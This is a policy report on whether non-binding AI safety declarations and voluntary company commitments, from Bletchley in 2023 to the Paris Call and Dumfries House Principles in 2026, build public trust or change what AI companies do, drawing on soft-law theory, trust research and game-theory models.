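# Non-binding AI safety declarations: whether they build public trust and change what AI companies do

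## What the AI safety declarations say and why they appeal to public trust

AI safety declarations are public statements in which governments, companies or both set out shared aims for developing artificial intelligence safely, without creating any legal duty. The first prominent one came out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi produced others. Two more appeared in late 2026. French president Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November, and the Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III convened in Scotland. AI companies have also made their own promises, including commitments to the White House in 2023 and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in 2026.

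Officials who present these declarations often cite public trust as a reason for them. The usual argument is that people will accept and use AI if they believe somebody is keeping it safe, and that a public promise helps them believe it. The argument depends on how the public reacts and what the companies do afterwards, and nobody can settle either question by reading the documents.

A declaration of principles states shared aims and creates no legal duty. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to do specific things. Breaking the promise carries no legal penalty in itself, though a company that misleads customers or investors about its practices may still break other laws. Both are soft law, meaning norms, codes and pledges that aim to guide conduct but that, unlike hard law, courts will not enforce as such. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given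 time, so the models it covers keep changing. A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do if those risks reach set levels. Third-party evaluation is testing or auditing by a body independent of the company.

Public trust is people's willingness to rely on AI, its makers or its regulators, as measured by surveys or behaviour. Trustworthiness is whether AI, its makers or its regulators deserve that reliance, whatever people believe. Compliance means following the text of a commitment, which may or may not reduce risk. Showing that a commitment changed anything requires knowing what the company would have done had it not signed. Critics also worry that firms' promises to restrain themselves may weaken demand for binding law, an effect this report calls pre-emption by promise.

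### Bletchley, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, the first day of a summit hosted by the British government. The summit's main diplomatic achievement was getting both the United States and China to sign. AI companies attended, but only governments adopted the declaration, and it placed no legal or moral obligation on companies.

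The governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They affirmed that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for the safety of their systems, and pointed to safety testing and evaluations as ways to meet it. Their own agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies in their own countries, while accepting that national approaches might differ.

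The Bletchley Declaration asks little of companies. It "encourages" developers to offer "context-appropriate transparency" about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. It sets no date, danger level or test for doing so, so a company could be unsure whether it had complied, and later researchers have almost nothing to score it against. Any effect the declaration had must therefore have come through what governments did next.

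### Seoul, May 2024

The next summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted together, produced separate documents for states and for companies. In the Seoul Declaration of 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union committed themselves to AI that is safe, innovative and inclusive, three aims they called interrelated. They also supported creating public AI safety institutes and cooperation among them. China joined neither this declaration nor the longer statement that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued the next day. Like the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Declaration acknowledged that frontier developers have a special responsibility but left others to work out the details.

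Sixteen companies supplied some of those details on the same day, when they agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British government published "in furtherance of safe and trustworthy AI". They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI, as well as firms from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. By February 2025, more companies had signed, including Nvidia, bringing the total to twenty.

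Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the following summit, in France. The preamble also commits signatories to a list of current good practices that closely follows the White House commitments: red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by staff and outsiders, protection of unreleased models against theft, rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-generated audio and images, and public reports on what models can and cannot do. Eight numbered clauses follow. In them the company promises to:

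- I. Assess the risks of its frontier models across their life cycle, always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover the model's capabilities, the setting of its use, and how well the safeguards work. Results from independent evaluators and governments should also count, again as appropriate.
- II. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, and monitor how close its models come to them. The company should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them.
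- III. Explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds. These include changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy.
- IV. Lay down what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It will go on developing or deploying the model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve that, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
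- V. Keep investing in its ability to carry out the first four clauses, and take account of emerging science, best practice and international standards.
- VI. Build and review internal governance for all this, with named roles and responsibilities and sufficient resources.
- VII. Give the public information on how it is carrying out the previous clauses, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should share the fuller detail with trusted actors such as its home government.
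- VIII. Explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its models' risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework.

Clause IV is the most important. A company that promises not to build a model is promising to give up revenue and possibly a lead over competitors, and none of the other declarations contains a promise to give up as much. But the company sets the threshold itself under clause II, and also assesses under clause IV whether a model has stayed below it. The preamble allows signatories to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they publish the change and their reasons. So a company whose model came close to a threshold could redefine the threshold, explain why, and still comply with the wording of the commitments. This could be a sensible correction or an evasion, depending on the reasons, and the commitments do not make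 anyone responsible for judging them.

Clause VIII is weaker than it appears because a company can comply without involving any outsiders in its risk assessments, as long as it says so publicly. The word "severe" is undefined, and "as appropriate" qualifies several of the duties that would involve independent evaluators or governments.

Outsiders can check much of what the Seoul commitments require. They can see whether a company published a framework by the deadline, and whether it contains thresholds or a procedure for crossing them. This makes Seoul the best declaration in the series for judging compliance, though outsiders can mainly check documents. A well-written framework shows compliance with clauses II to IV, but it doesn't show whether engineers follow it when a release date is near.

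### Paris and New Delhi, 2025 and 2026

Companies had to publish their frameworks by the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025. By then, the governments' attention had moved elsewhere. As the columnist Parmy Olson pointed out, the "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 had become an "AI Action Summit", and Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. Representatives of more than 100 countries came, and about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a 799-word final statement. The signatories called for AI that is inclusive, sustainable and widely accessible, as well as safe and trustworthy. They noted the voluntary commitments from Seoul but asked companies for nothing new. Olson concluded that the agreement does almost nothing to make the technology safer, and the text alone gives little reason to disagree.

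The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, quotes the British government's complaint that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. Commentators could only guess what the Americans disliked in the statement. RUSI reported wide speculation about its language on diversity and inclusivity. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* similarly suggested that the calls for inclusive AI and for adherence to international frameworks might have looked like ideological bias to the Trump administration.

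Two governments declined to sign the Paris statement even though it created no legal duty, so signing a declaration evidently has some political drawbacks, at least for states. We can't infer the same for companies, because they were not parties to the statement.

A year later, official delegations from more than 80 countries attended the fourth summit in New Delhi. They organised their final declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars, including democratising AI resources and safe and trusted AI. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an independent French think tank on major AI risks, titled its newsletter review of the outcome *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). Leading AI companies adopted a separate set of New Delhi Frontier AI commitments at the summit, covering insights from real-world usage data and the evaluation of models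 across languages and contexts. But neither this summit nor the previous one added to what the companies had promised in Seoul on thresholds for severe risk.

### The Paris Call, November 2026

The Paris Call reversed that drift by having states and companies sign the same document. Macron gathered about 50 heads of state and government, company leaders and researchers in Paris and by video on 9 November 2026, and the French presidency posted the text that evening as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The signatories presented it as a continuation of earlier efforts, including the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The latter is apparently the September appeal that leaders of more than twenty countries, but not France, had backed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

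Official lists of the signatories differ. The Canadian version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs) and four civil-society groups, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The next day's Dutch version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI and all the civil-society groups. According to a note on the Canadian page, the statement remains open to new endorsements. That would account for the extra states but not for the omission of Sakana AI, whose position is therefore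 uncertain.

The missing signatories matter more than the discrepancy. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that neither the United States nor China signed, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either. Only five of the twenty companies behind the Seoul commitments appear on the Paris lists (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI), and no Chinese developer does. Several of the new names do not build frontier general-purpose models. For example, Synthesia makes AI video, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models.

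The text has three parts. In the first, the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over the models. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository.

The middle part covers responsibility, and its promises are more specific. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". The mention of internal use matters because a company may run a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it. Developers acknowledge the danger of abliteration, the removal of a model's learned refusals by editing its weights, but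 promise no particular remedy. Governments recognise a need for laws that make clear who is liable after large-scale damage.

In the last part, on warnings, the signatories call for rapid alert systems and a common way of classifying serious incidents. Governments also commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers and protection against retaliation.

Developers promise to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company can keep this promise without changing what it does. The signatories also promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. Companies must obey any binding rules anyway, and in a country that has none, they have nothing yet to comply with.

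The Call contains even less on verification. The French and Dutch versions list "verification" among the matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian version omits it, and no later passage returns to it. The Call also lacks the deadline and the promise to stop at a threshold that made the Seoul commitments stronger.

CeSIA objected that the Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc observed that it contains no shared risk limits. CeSIA is clearly right, because the text sets no penalties and names no monitor. Macron announced that everyone present had made commitments on evaluation, sharing alerts and the responsibility of developers, and he spoke of security guaranteed by each participant's commitment. This does little to answer CeSIA, which objects to relying on such commitments. A better defence would be that later laws need common evaluation methods and incident categories, which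 states and companies can start developing now. That defence would hold only if the signatories did develop them, and the Call sets no deadline for doing so.

### The Dumfries House Principles, December 2026

The Dumfries House Principles on AI, a different kind of document, followed less than a month later. King Charles had met AI leaders in September at Dumfries House, an estate in Ayrshire. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, then developed the text with the participants in confidential talks. It announced the principles in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) on 4 December, the day of a reception at Buckingham Palace.

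Reports differ on whether the companies signed the principles. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes a statement that powerful AI companies "have put their names to". But Ditchley's announcement names no signatories, and lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those who contributed to the principles' development. The notice from the King's own charity, D'Cruz's *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (2026), names no signatories either. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the five-page document has no list of signatories. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), says more cautiously that the guidelines were "developed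 with" the companies. So the companies helped to draft the principles, and some of their executives praised them in public. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, said that the company welcomed them, which is not a promise to follow them.

The ten principles are broad and apply to robots as well as software. They call AI "an essential engine of human progress" and treat prudence in frontier development as common sense. They say that AI must serve people and the environment, that those who hold power must answer for how they use it, and that humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. They also say that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and that it can and should improve work and education.

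Some of the explanations under these headings are more specific. According to Faisal, only a human may decide to take a life, find someone guilty, lock them up or refuse them care. Thesis9, citing Politico, adds that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI takes part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. Outsiders could check whether a company or government had broken these rules. The call for "prudence" in frontier development gives no way to measure it, whereas the Seoul commitments include thresholds in this area.

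Ditchley openly says that it aims to frame values and limits against which people might judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions of value. The King seemed to want something more practical. *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (ABC News, 2026) quotes his speech, in which he hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation of these principles", although no body exists to implement them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the text but told the BBC, as Thesis9 reports, that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

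### Three uses of the word "trust"

The documents and their sponsors invoke trust throughout, and they do not always mean the same thing by it.

Some supporters of the declarations expect public trust to follow from safer AI. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary in 2023, presented the Bletchley Declaration as the start of a global effort to "build public trust by ensuring the technology's safe development". Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, made a similar argument when he responded to the Dumfries House Principles. He said engineers would have to put the principles into practice by testing and monitoring systems and by making clear who is accountable at each stage, and that this, "done well", would give people confidence. On this view, a declaration builds trust only if it changes what companies do and the public notices the change.

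In other declarations, trust is a means to adoption. The Bletchley signatories welcomed efforts to foster "public trust and confidence in AI systems to fully realise their potential". In the 2025 Paris statement, governments said that harnessing AI's benefits "depends on advancing Trust and Safety". The link is most explicit in the Paris Call, where compliance with standards and independent evaluation serve to "foster the necessary trust among all stakeholders and enable wider adoption of AI". This aim is reasonable, because unfounded suspicion can keep people from using technology that is safe and useful. But a government that mainly wants adoption could count a declaration as a success if surveys showed more trust, even if no company had changed its conduct. People would then rely more on AI systems that were no more trustworthy than before.

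Ditchley's announcement of the Dumfries House Principles describes their aim as building trust "by making clear both its potential and the responsibilities that come with it". This phrasing nearly leaves out the safety step, because making responsibilities clear is communication, and trustworthiness depends on whether anybody fulfils them.

Trust between governments and companies is a separate kind of trust. Under the Seoul commitments, a company should share unpublished information with "trusted actors", meaning home governments and other bodies. The Paris Call's phrase "all stakeholders" also covers this relationship, and its plans for alerts and incident reports depend on it, since a company is unlikely to report an embarrassing failure to an official it expects to leak it. This kind of trust may improve safety without the public knowing about it. It can also conflict with public trust,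 because confidential arrangements give citizens little to examine.

The evidence needed to settle whether the declarations build trust depends on what trust means. Donelan's meaning requires proof that companies behaved more safely and that the public responded to the change. If trust means willingness to adopt AI, the evidence need only show a change in people's attitudes toward AI or their use of it. Evidence of trust between officials and companies would be found in what companies disclose to governments, much of which is not public.

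Two claims remain to be tested, and either could be true without the other. The first is that non-binding declarations and voluntary commitments raise public trust in AI, in the companies that make it or in those who oversee it. The second is that they lead companies to develop AI more safely than they would have without signing.

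## How a non-binding promise could change conduct or earn trust

Governments and companies keep many promises that no court would enforce, because breaking them has other consequences. A company that breaks one may lose customers, staff or political goodwill. Whether those losses outweigh what it saves by breaking the promise depends on details that differ between AI declarations, such as how precise the wording is and how much outsiders can see of what the company does. Much of the theory about such promises comes from international law, where states often make important agreements that are not legally binding.

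### Why anyone signs an unenforceable agreement

In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) ask why states routinely make non-binding agreements, such as the Basle Accords on bank regulation, when parties who want each other to honour negotiated terms should choose the strongest commitment available. Large private companies usually do choose it. They may sign a non-binding letter of intent early on, but Guzman and Meyer would be surprised to see General Motors leave its agreements with major suppliers legally unenforceable.

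Some agreements need no enforcement. When each party mainly wants to do what the others do, a text stating the common rule is enough. Guzman and Meyer's example is a memorandum under which 27 member states harmonise their inspections of ships. Some of the Paris Call is like this. Once a standard format for evaluation results exists, for example, a company has little to gain from using a different one. A promise to abandon a dangerous model is different because the temptation to break it is greatest when the promise matters most.

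States may also choose soft law because they are unsure whether today's rule will suit them in ten years. A soft agreement makes it easier for one state to depart from the rule in the hope that others will follow, which can update the rule faster than a formal renegotiation. It also makes cheating easier. Guzman and Meyer expect states to choose soft law when the likely gains from updating exceed the likely losses from cheating. This is probably the strongest argument for soft law on frontier AI, where the models change quickly. The Seoul commitments also leave room for revision, with the same risk that a company will present an evasion as an update.

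Guzman and Meyer also argue that states avoid binding treaties because punishing a breach destroys value. When a private firm breaks a contract, it pays damages to the other side, whereas a state that breaks a treaty loses reputation and no one gains what it loses. So a treaty prevents some breaches but makes the remaining ones more damaging for the parties as a group. This argument applies poorly to AI companies, since a government can fine a company and keep the money. Their remaining explanation concerns the non-binding rulings that international tribunals issue on binding rules, and it hardly applies because the AI declarations set up no tribunal.

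Guzman and Meyer call an agreement soft if it is not binding. They also note a minority view, which they associate with Abbott and Snidal (2000), that vague obligations are soft too. That view helps distinguish the Bletchley Declaration, which is both non-binding and vague, from the Seoul commitments, which are non-binding but fairly precise in places. Political scientists also consider an agreement softer if it gives third parties less authority to interpret and apply it, and by this measure both documents are very soft. Soft agreements are easier to reach and leave each party more control over its own affairs.

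Guzman and Meyer point out that a party that agrees to leave a promise non-binding should be able to get a more demanding promise in return, which may change behaviour more than a weak treaty would. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot control may be an example, because sixteen companies would probably not have accepted that as an enforceable duty in May 2024.

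States sometimes follow rules that do not bind them. The United States never ratified SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting strategic weapons, and in 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would not seek ratification. Both countries still followed the treaty's rules for several years, each on condition that the other did. This kind of reciprocity is much harder with many parties. If one of the twenty Seoul signatories skipped its safety tests, the other nineteen could hardly punish it by skipping theirs.

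Guzman (2003) lists three ways to make the consequences of breaking an international agreement more serious: making it a treaty, requiring the parties to submit disputes to a settlement procedure, and monitoring what they do. The Seoul commitments and the Paris Call use none of them.

### What could hold a company to its word

Reputation is the most obvious reason to keep a non-binding promise. A party that breaks its word will find it harder to get anything in exchange for its next promise, and AI companies constantly ask customers, employees and officials to take their word. But Guzman and Meyer doubt that reputation is enough to hold states to their promises, because third parties may not see a breach, and without a neutral judge the injured party cannot convincingly show who was at fault. Both problems are worse for AI, because the conduct happens inside a company and the injured party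 is the general public.

A common standard makes it easier to prove that a company has fallen short. After Seoul, critics could say that a company had missed a deadline it had accepted, which is easier to show than carelessness and harder to dismiss as a difference of opinion. This works only where the text is specific. Bletchley's "context-appropriate transparency" is too vague for critics to embarrass a company for breaching it.

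Companies may also keep their promises to persuade legislators that a binding law is unnecessary. This works only if the threat of legislation is credible and officials are willing to act on a breach. If the promise convinces legislators to drop their plans, however, the company loses one of its reasons for keeping it. This is one way a promise can pre-empt a law, an effect researchers have studied in experiments.

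Inside the company, a published commitment gives safety staff something to cite when a product team wants to skip a test. It can justify a budget and a named person in charge, as the Seoul commitments require. Staff also see breaches that outsiders would miss. But they need enough authority to win the argument, and they need to stay at the company. In mid-2024, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and senior safety researchers left. Neither change triggered any outside mechanism, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of six ways of governing AI.

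Commitments could also spread to companies that never signed them. Once most suppliers have a safety framework, business customers might ask every supplier for one. Employees take habits with them when they change jobs, and courts sometimes treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care. The Paris Call depends on this spread more than the Seoul commitments did, because several leading developers did not sign it.

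Competition works against non-binding promises. A company that doesn't sign can save the money and time that a signatory spends on safety. Rost argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow, so voluntary commitments tend to erode even if every laboratory meant them at the start.

Some companies may never have meant to keep their promises. Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that are free to make and do not bind the speaker. Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when two drivers tell each other which side of the road they will use. It is much less informative when the speaker gains if the listener believes something false. A careless AI company would like the public to think it is careful, so it has reason to sign whatever a careful company would sign.

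A company can also adopt a policy only on paper. It writes a framework, puts someone in charge of it and publishes a report every year, but decides what to release the same way it did before. The paperwork might make safety slightly worse by taking up the time of people who could have improved it.

### A worked example: when keeping the promise pays

A simple inequality shows how these forces combine. The numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars. Suppose that a company keeps a safety promise only if

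c ≤ d(R + qL)

Here c is the cost of keeping the promise, including any sales lost through delay, d is the chance that outsiders see a breach, and R is the loss of reputation if they do. A visible breach also raises the chance of binding law by q, and that law would cost the company L. The right-hand side is the company's expected loss from breaking the promise.

Let c = 40, R = 30, q = 0.1 and L = 300. The company then loses 30 + 0.1 × 300 = 60 from a breach that outsiders see. If they see half of all breaches, the expected loss is 30, which is less than c, so the company breaks the promise. If they see 90%, the expected loss is 54, and the company keeps the promise. The company switches when outsiders see two-thirds of breaches (d = 2/3), because the expected loss then equals c.

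| Situation | c | d | Cost of a visible breach | Expected loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague promise | 40 | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | Breaks it |
| Precise promise | 40 | 0.9 | 60 | 54 | Keeps it |
| Precise promise, after a rival breaks its own | 65 | 0.9 | 60 | 54 | Breaks it |
| Precise promise, no threat of law (q = 0) | 40 | 0.9 | 30 | 27 | Breaks it |
| Vague promise, stronger threat of law (q = 0.2) | 40 | 0.5 | 90 | 45 | Keeps it |

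Vague wording lowers d, because a breach that nobody can prove has much the same effect here as one that nobody sees. If a company promises to let a named outside laboratory test each model and to publish the results before release, anyone can see whether it did. But if it promises only "appropriate" testing, outsiders may know exactly what it did and still disagree about whether it broke its word.

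When a rival breaks its promise, c rises because a company that still runs its tests loses customers to one that doesn't. At c = 65, the company would break its promise even if it were certain to be caught. It would also break its promise in this example if the threat of law were removed, because reputation alone is worth only 30. A stronger threat can make up for a low chance of detection, as the last row shows.

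The inequality overstates the threat of regulation. A new law would usually bind the company's competitors as well, and a large company might not mind a law that smaller rivals could barely afford. L could then be much lower than the cost of compliance suggests. And if the law would hurt all the signatories, the company that provoked it would bear only part of the damage.

A company can also keep a promise without changing its conduct. If it would have run the tests anyway, c is zero and it keeps the promise at any level of detection, but the promise has achieved nothing. A promise changes conduct only when keeping it costs the company something and breaking it would cost more.

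### A worked example: what a signature reveals

The public can see which companies signed a declaration but usually can't see how carefully they work, so it has to infer their care from their signatures. A signature is weaker evidence of care when many careless companies would also have signed.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all AI companies are careful, and that 95% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones sign a declaration. Out of 200 companies, 95 careful and 90 careless ones sign, so the chance that a given signatory is careful is 95/185, or about 51%. A signature should therefore barely change the view of an observer who started at 50%.

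If the declaration were replaced with a pledge so burdensome to careless companies that only 20% of them signed, there would be 95 careful signatories and 20 careless ones. The estimated chance that a signatory is careful would rise to 95/115, or about 83%. Such a pledge might give an outside evaluator the right to publish whatever it finds, or commit the company to pay a large sum if it releases a model without the promised tests. The burden has to fall mainly on careless companies, so an expensive signing ceremony that cost every company the same would not separate them from careful ones.

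A demanding pledge can also put off careful companies, for instance because they fear leaks or lawsuits. If only half of them signed, along with 20% of the careless ones, the estimated chance that a signer is careful would be about 71%. A government would therefore write a less demanding pledge if it wanted many signatures than if it wanted informative ones.

Refusing to sign can reveal more than signing does. With the easy declaration, only 5 careful and 10 careless companies refuse, so an observer should lower the estimated chance that a refuser is careful from 50% to about 33%. This inference is risky in practice, since a company may refuse because it dislikes the politics of a summit or takes promises unusually seriously.

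In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill gives an example of an informative signal. She trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it makes itself vulnerable to her by letting her return them without questions. If customers are honest, this policy costs a shop little when its socks are good and a lot when they are bad, so offering it is evidence of quality. The AI declarations contain almost nothing comparable, although the Seoul deadline exposed companies to some embarrassment if they missed it.

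### Why trust may be the wrong target

O'Neill argues more broadly that raising trust is a bad aim, because people can trust too much, as those who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff did. She wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. To place trust well, people need to judge whether somebody is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach children to read, for example, but not to drive the school minibus. Pollsters who ask whether people trust teachers in general leave out the detail needed for a sensible judgement.

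In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill adds that trustworthiness is much harder to measure than trust, because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy. Neither can be inferred from the other. For example, parents who distrusted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were wrong, and their mistake put children at risk. This gives some support to officials who worry about unfounded suspicion of AI, but the remedy is evidence that people can use, and a general promise of safety provides little of it.

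O'Neill judges any system of accountability by whether it makes people perform better and whether it helps outsiders decide whom to trust. A system can do the first without the second. Institutions publish long, technical reports that few people can assess, or simple rankings that leave out too much. A company's safety framework may well have this problem. An engineer could learn a great deal from a well-written one, but most of the public would have to rely on someone else's reading of it.

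Her historical claims are weaker because they conflict. In the auditing lecture, she says polls generally show that public trust fell while accountability grew, and she takes this as a sign that accountability may be the wrong remedy. In the talk about rebuilding trust, she says polls over time give little evidence of a decline. Her argument for aiming at trustworthiness does not depend on either claim.

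*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a research review by the psychologists Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), similarly separates whether an AI system deserves trust, whether people think it does, whether they say they would rely on it, and whether they actually do. Any of these can change without the others. In one cross-cultural study in the review, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but revised their judgements by a similar amount after hearing from either. Evidence is mixed on whether more interpretable systems win more trust. People form impressions from limited cues, so a royal reception or a signing ceremony could conceivably affect those impressions more than the text of the promise, which would make public trust less likely to track safety.

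Law might earn trust better than promises do. Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating for trust*, name the Bletchley Declaration among the initiatives that assume the right regulatory strategy can shape trust in AI. To examine that assumption, they draw on research into trust in automation and identify 16 factors that affect trust, some of which regulation can influence more than others. Regulation is more likely to affect trust by controlling the kinds of tasks AI may perform than by trying to make people aware of complacency and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

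By that standard most of the declarations are weak, because they don't restrict which tasks AI may perform. The Dumfries House Principles come closest to being strong, with their demand that humans make the gravest decisions. But the findings concern regulation, and a restriction that companies may ignore gives people less reason to change their minds.

Writing about public authorities' use of algorithms, Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024) argue in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* that trustworthiness depends on machines, humans and institutions together. A company's signature on a declaration is evidence about only one of these.

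### What game-theory models predict

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models the relationship between trust and enforcement as a game. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to build it safely, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. The model doesn't assume that players are fully rational. They copy others in their own group who are doing better, and the model tracks which behaviours spread.

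A developer gains from building safely only if u·x·z is greater than c_P. Here u is the penalty for unsafe development, x is the share of users who trust AI, z is the share of regulators who enforce the rules, and c_P is the extra cost of safety. This has much the same form as the inequality for keeping a promise, with enforcement in place of detection. If no regulator enforces the rules, z is zero and the developer never gains from building safely, however large the penalty.

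In the basic version of the game, enforcing always lowers a regulator's payoff, by c_R + x(1 − y)v, where c_R is the cost of enforcement, y the share of developers who build safely, and v the cost of punishing one who does not. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and developers stop building safely. Users still adopt AI if an unsafe system does them some good and otherwise reject it, so trust can be widespread in this model even when no developer builds safely.

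One of the two remedies Alalawi and colleagues try is rewarding regulators who catch unsafe developers. This can produce cycles in which regulators enforce, developers become safe, regulators relax because there is nobody left to catch, and unsafe development returns.

In the other remedy, users trust AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. Regulators in the model receive funding only when people adopt AI, so a regulator that stops enforcing loses its income. When all users trust and all developers comply, a regulator that enforces gains its funding, set at 4 in the simulations, minus the cost of enforcement. With a cost of 0.5 it gains 3.5, and users, regulators and developers can settle on trust, enforcement and safe development. With a cost of 5 it loses 1, and conditional trust is no longer enough. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for frontier AI, since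 evaluators need the same expensive computers and scarce experts as the companies.

Sceptical users help because they can tell a good regulator from a bad one and stop trusting the bad one. Declarations look fairly unpromising by comparison, because one that nearly every company would sign doesn't help users make that kind of distinction. Private auditors could do the regulator's job, but someone would have to pay them for finding problems, and users would have to know which auditors were good.

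These results come from a simple model, and nobody has observed them in the AI industry. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out much of the race between companies, and that race would presumably make safety harder to sustain. Users in the model also cannot choose between a safer product and a riskier one. If they could, a company might profit from a reputation for safety even without a regulator, and voluntary promises would look better.

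*Trust or Check?* (2026) models trust as something that changes over repeated dealings, and defines it as checking a partner's actions less often. It warns that incentives can let AI companies shift increasing risks onto their users. By this definition, if a declaration raises trust, people will check companies less. In the worked example of the company's choice, less checking lowers d, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 was enough to make the company break its promise. A declaration could therefore raise public trust and, by doing so, weaken its own influence on what companies do.

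### The commitments as institutions

Rost instead asks whether voluntary commitments meet the conditions that political theory sets for legitimate authority. He groups the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into one case, and rates it as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six tests. He rates five other arrangements the same way, including the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI.

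| Test | Question | Voluntary AI commitments | FDA device regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do those in charge give reasons that the people affected could reasonably accept? | Failing | Adequate |
| Accountability | Can an independent body find out what happened, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Failing | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct, restrict or halt the AI system? | Strained | Strong |
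| Non-domination | Can the people affected effectively contest decisions? | Failing | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the level where it works best? | Strained | Adequate |
| Institutional resilience | Are there backups if one part fails? | Failing | Strained |

Rost ranks the voluntary commitments lowest of the six arrangements, mainly because the companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results. He rates their corrigibility "strained" because companies can correct their own systems and have sometimes delayed or restricted a release, though he accepts that another reviewer might reasonably say "failing".

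The ratings are one person's judgements, and Rost says independent raters should repeat the exercise. He also cannot tell how much of the poor result is due to the commitments being voluntary and how much to the AI systems being so powerful. The comparison with medical devices suggests that the legal form matters a good deal. The FDA can order a device recalled, but nobody can do the same to a frontier model under the Seoul commitments.

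These tests measure whether an arrangement deserves authority, so a low score doesn't show that the commitments failed to change conduct. A company could behave more safely even under an arrangement that doesn't deserve authority. Rost himself credits the laboratories with building more safety infrastructure than any law required, though they might have built it without signing anything.

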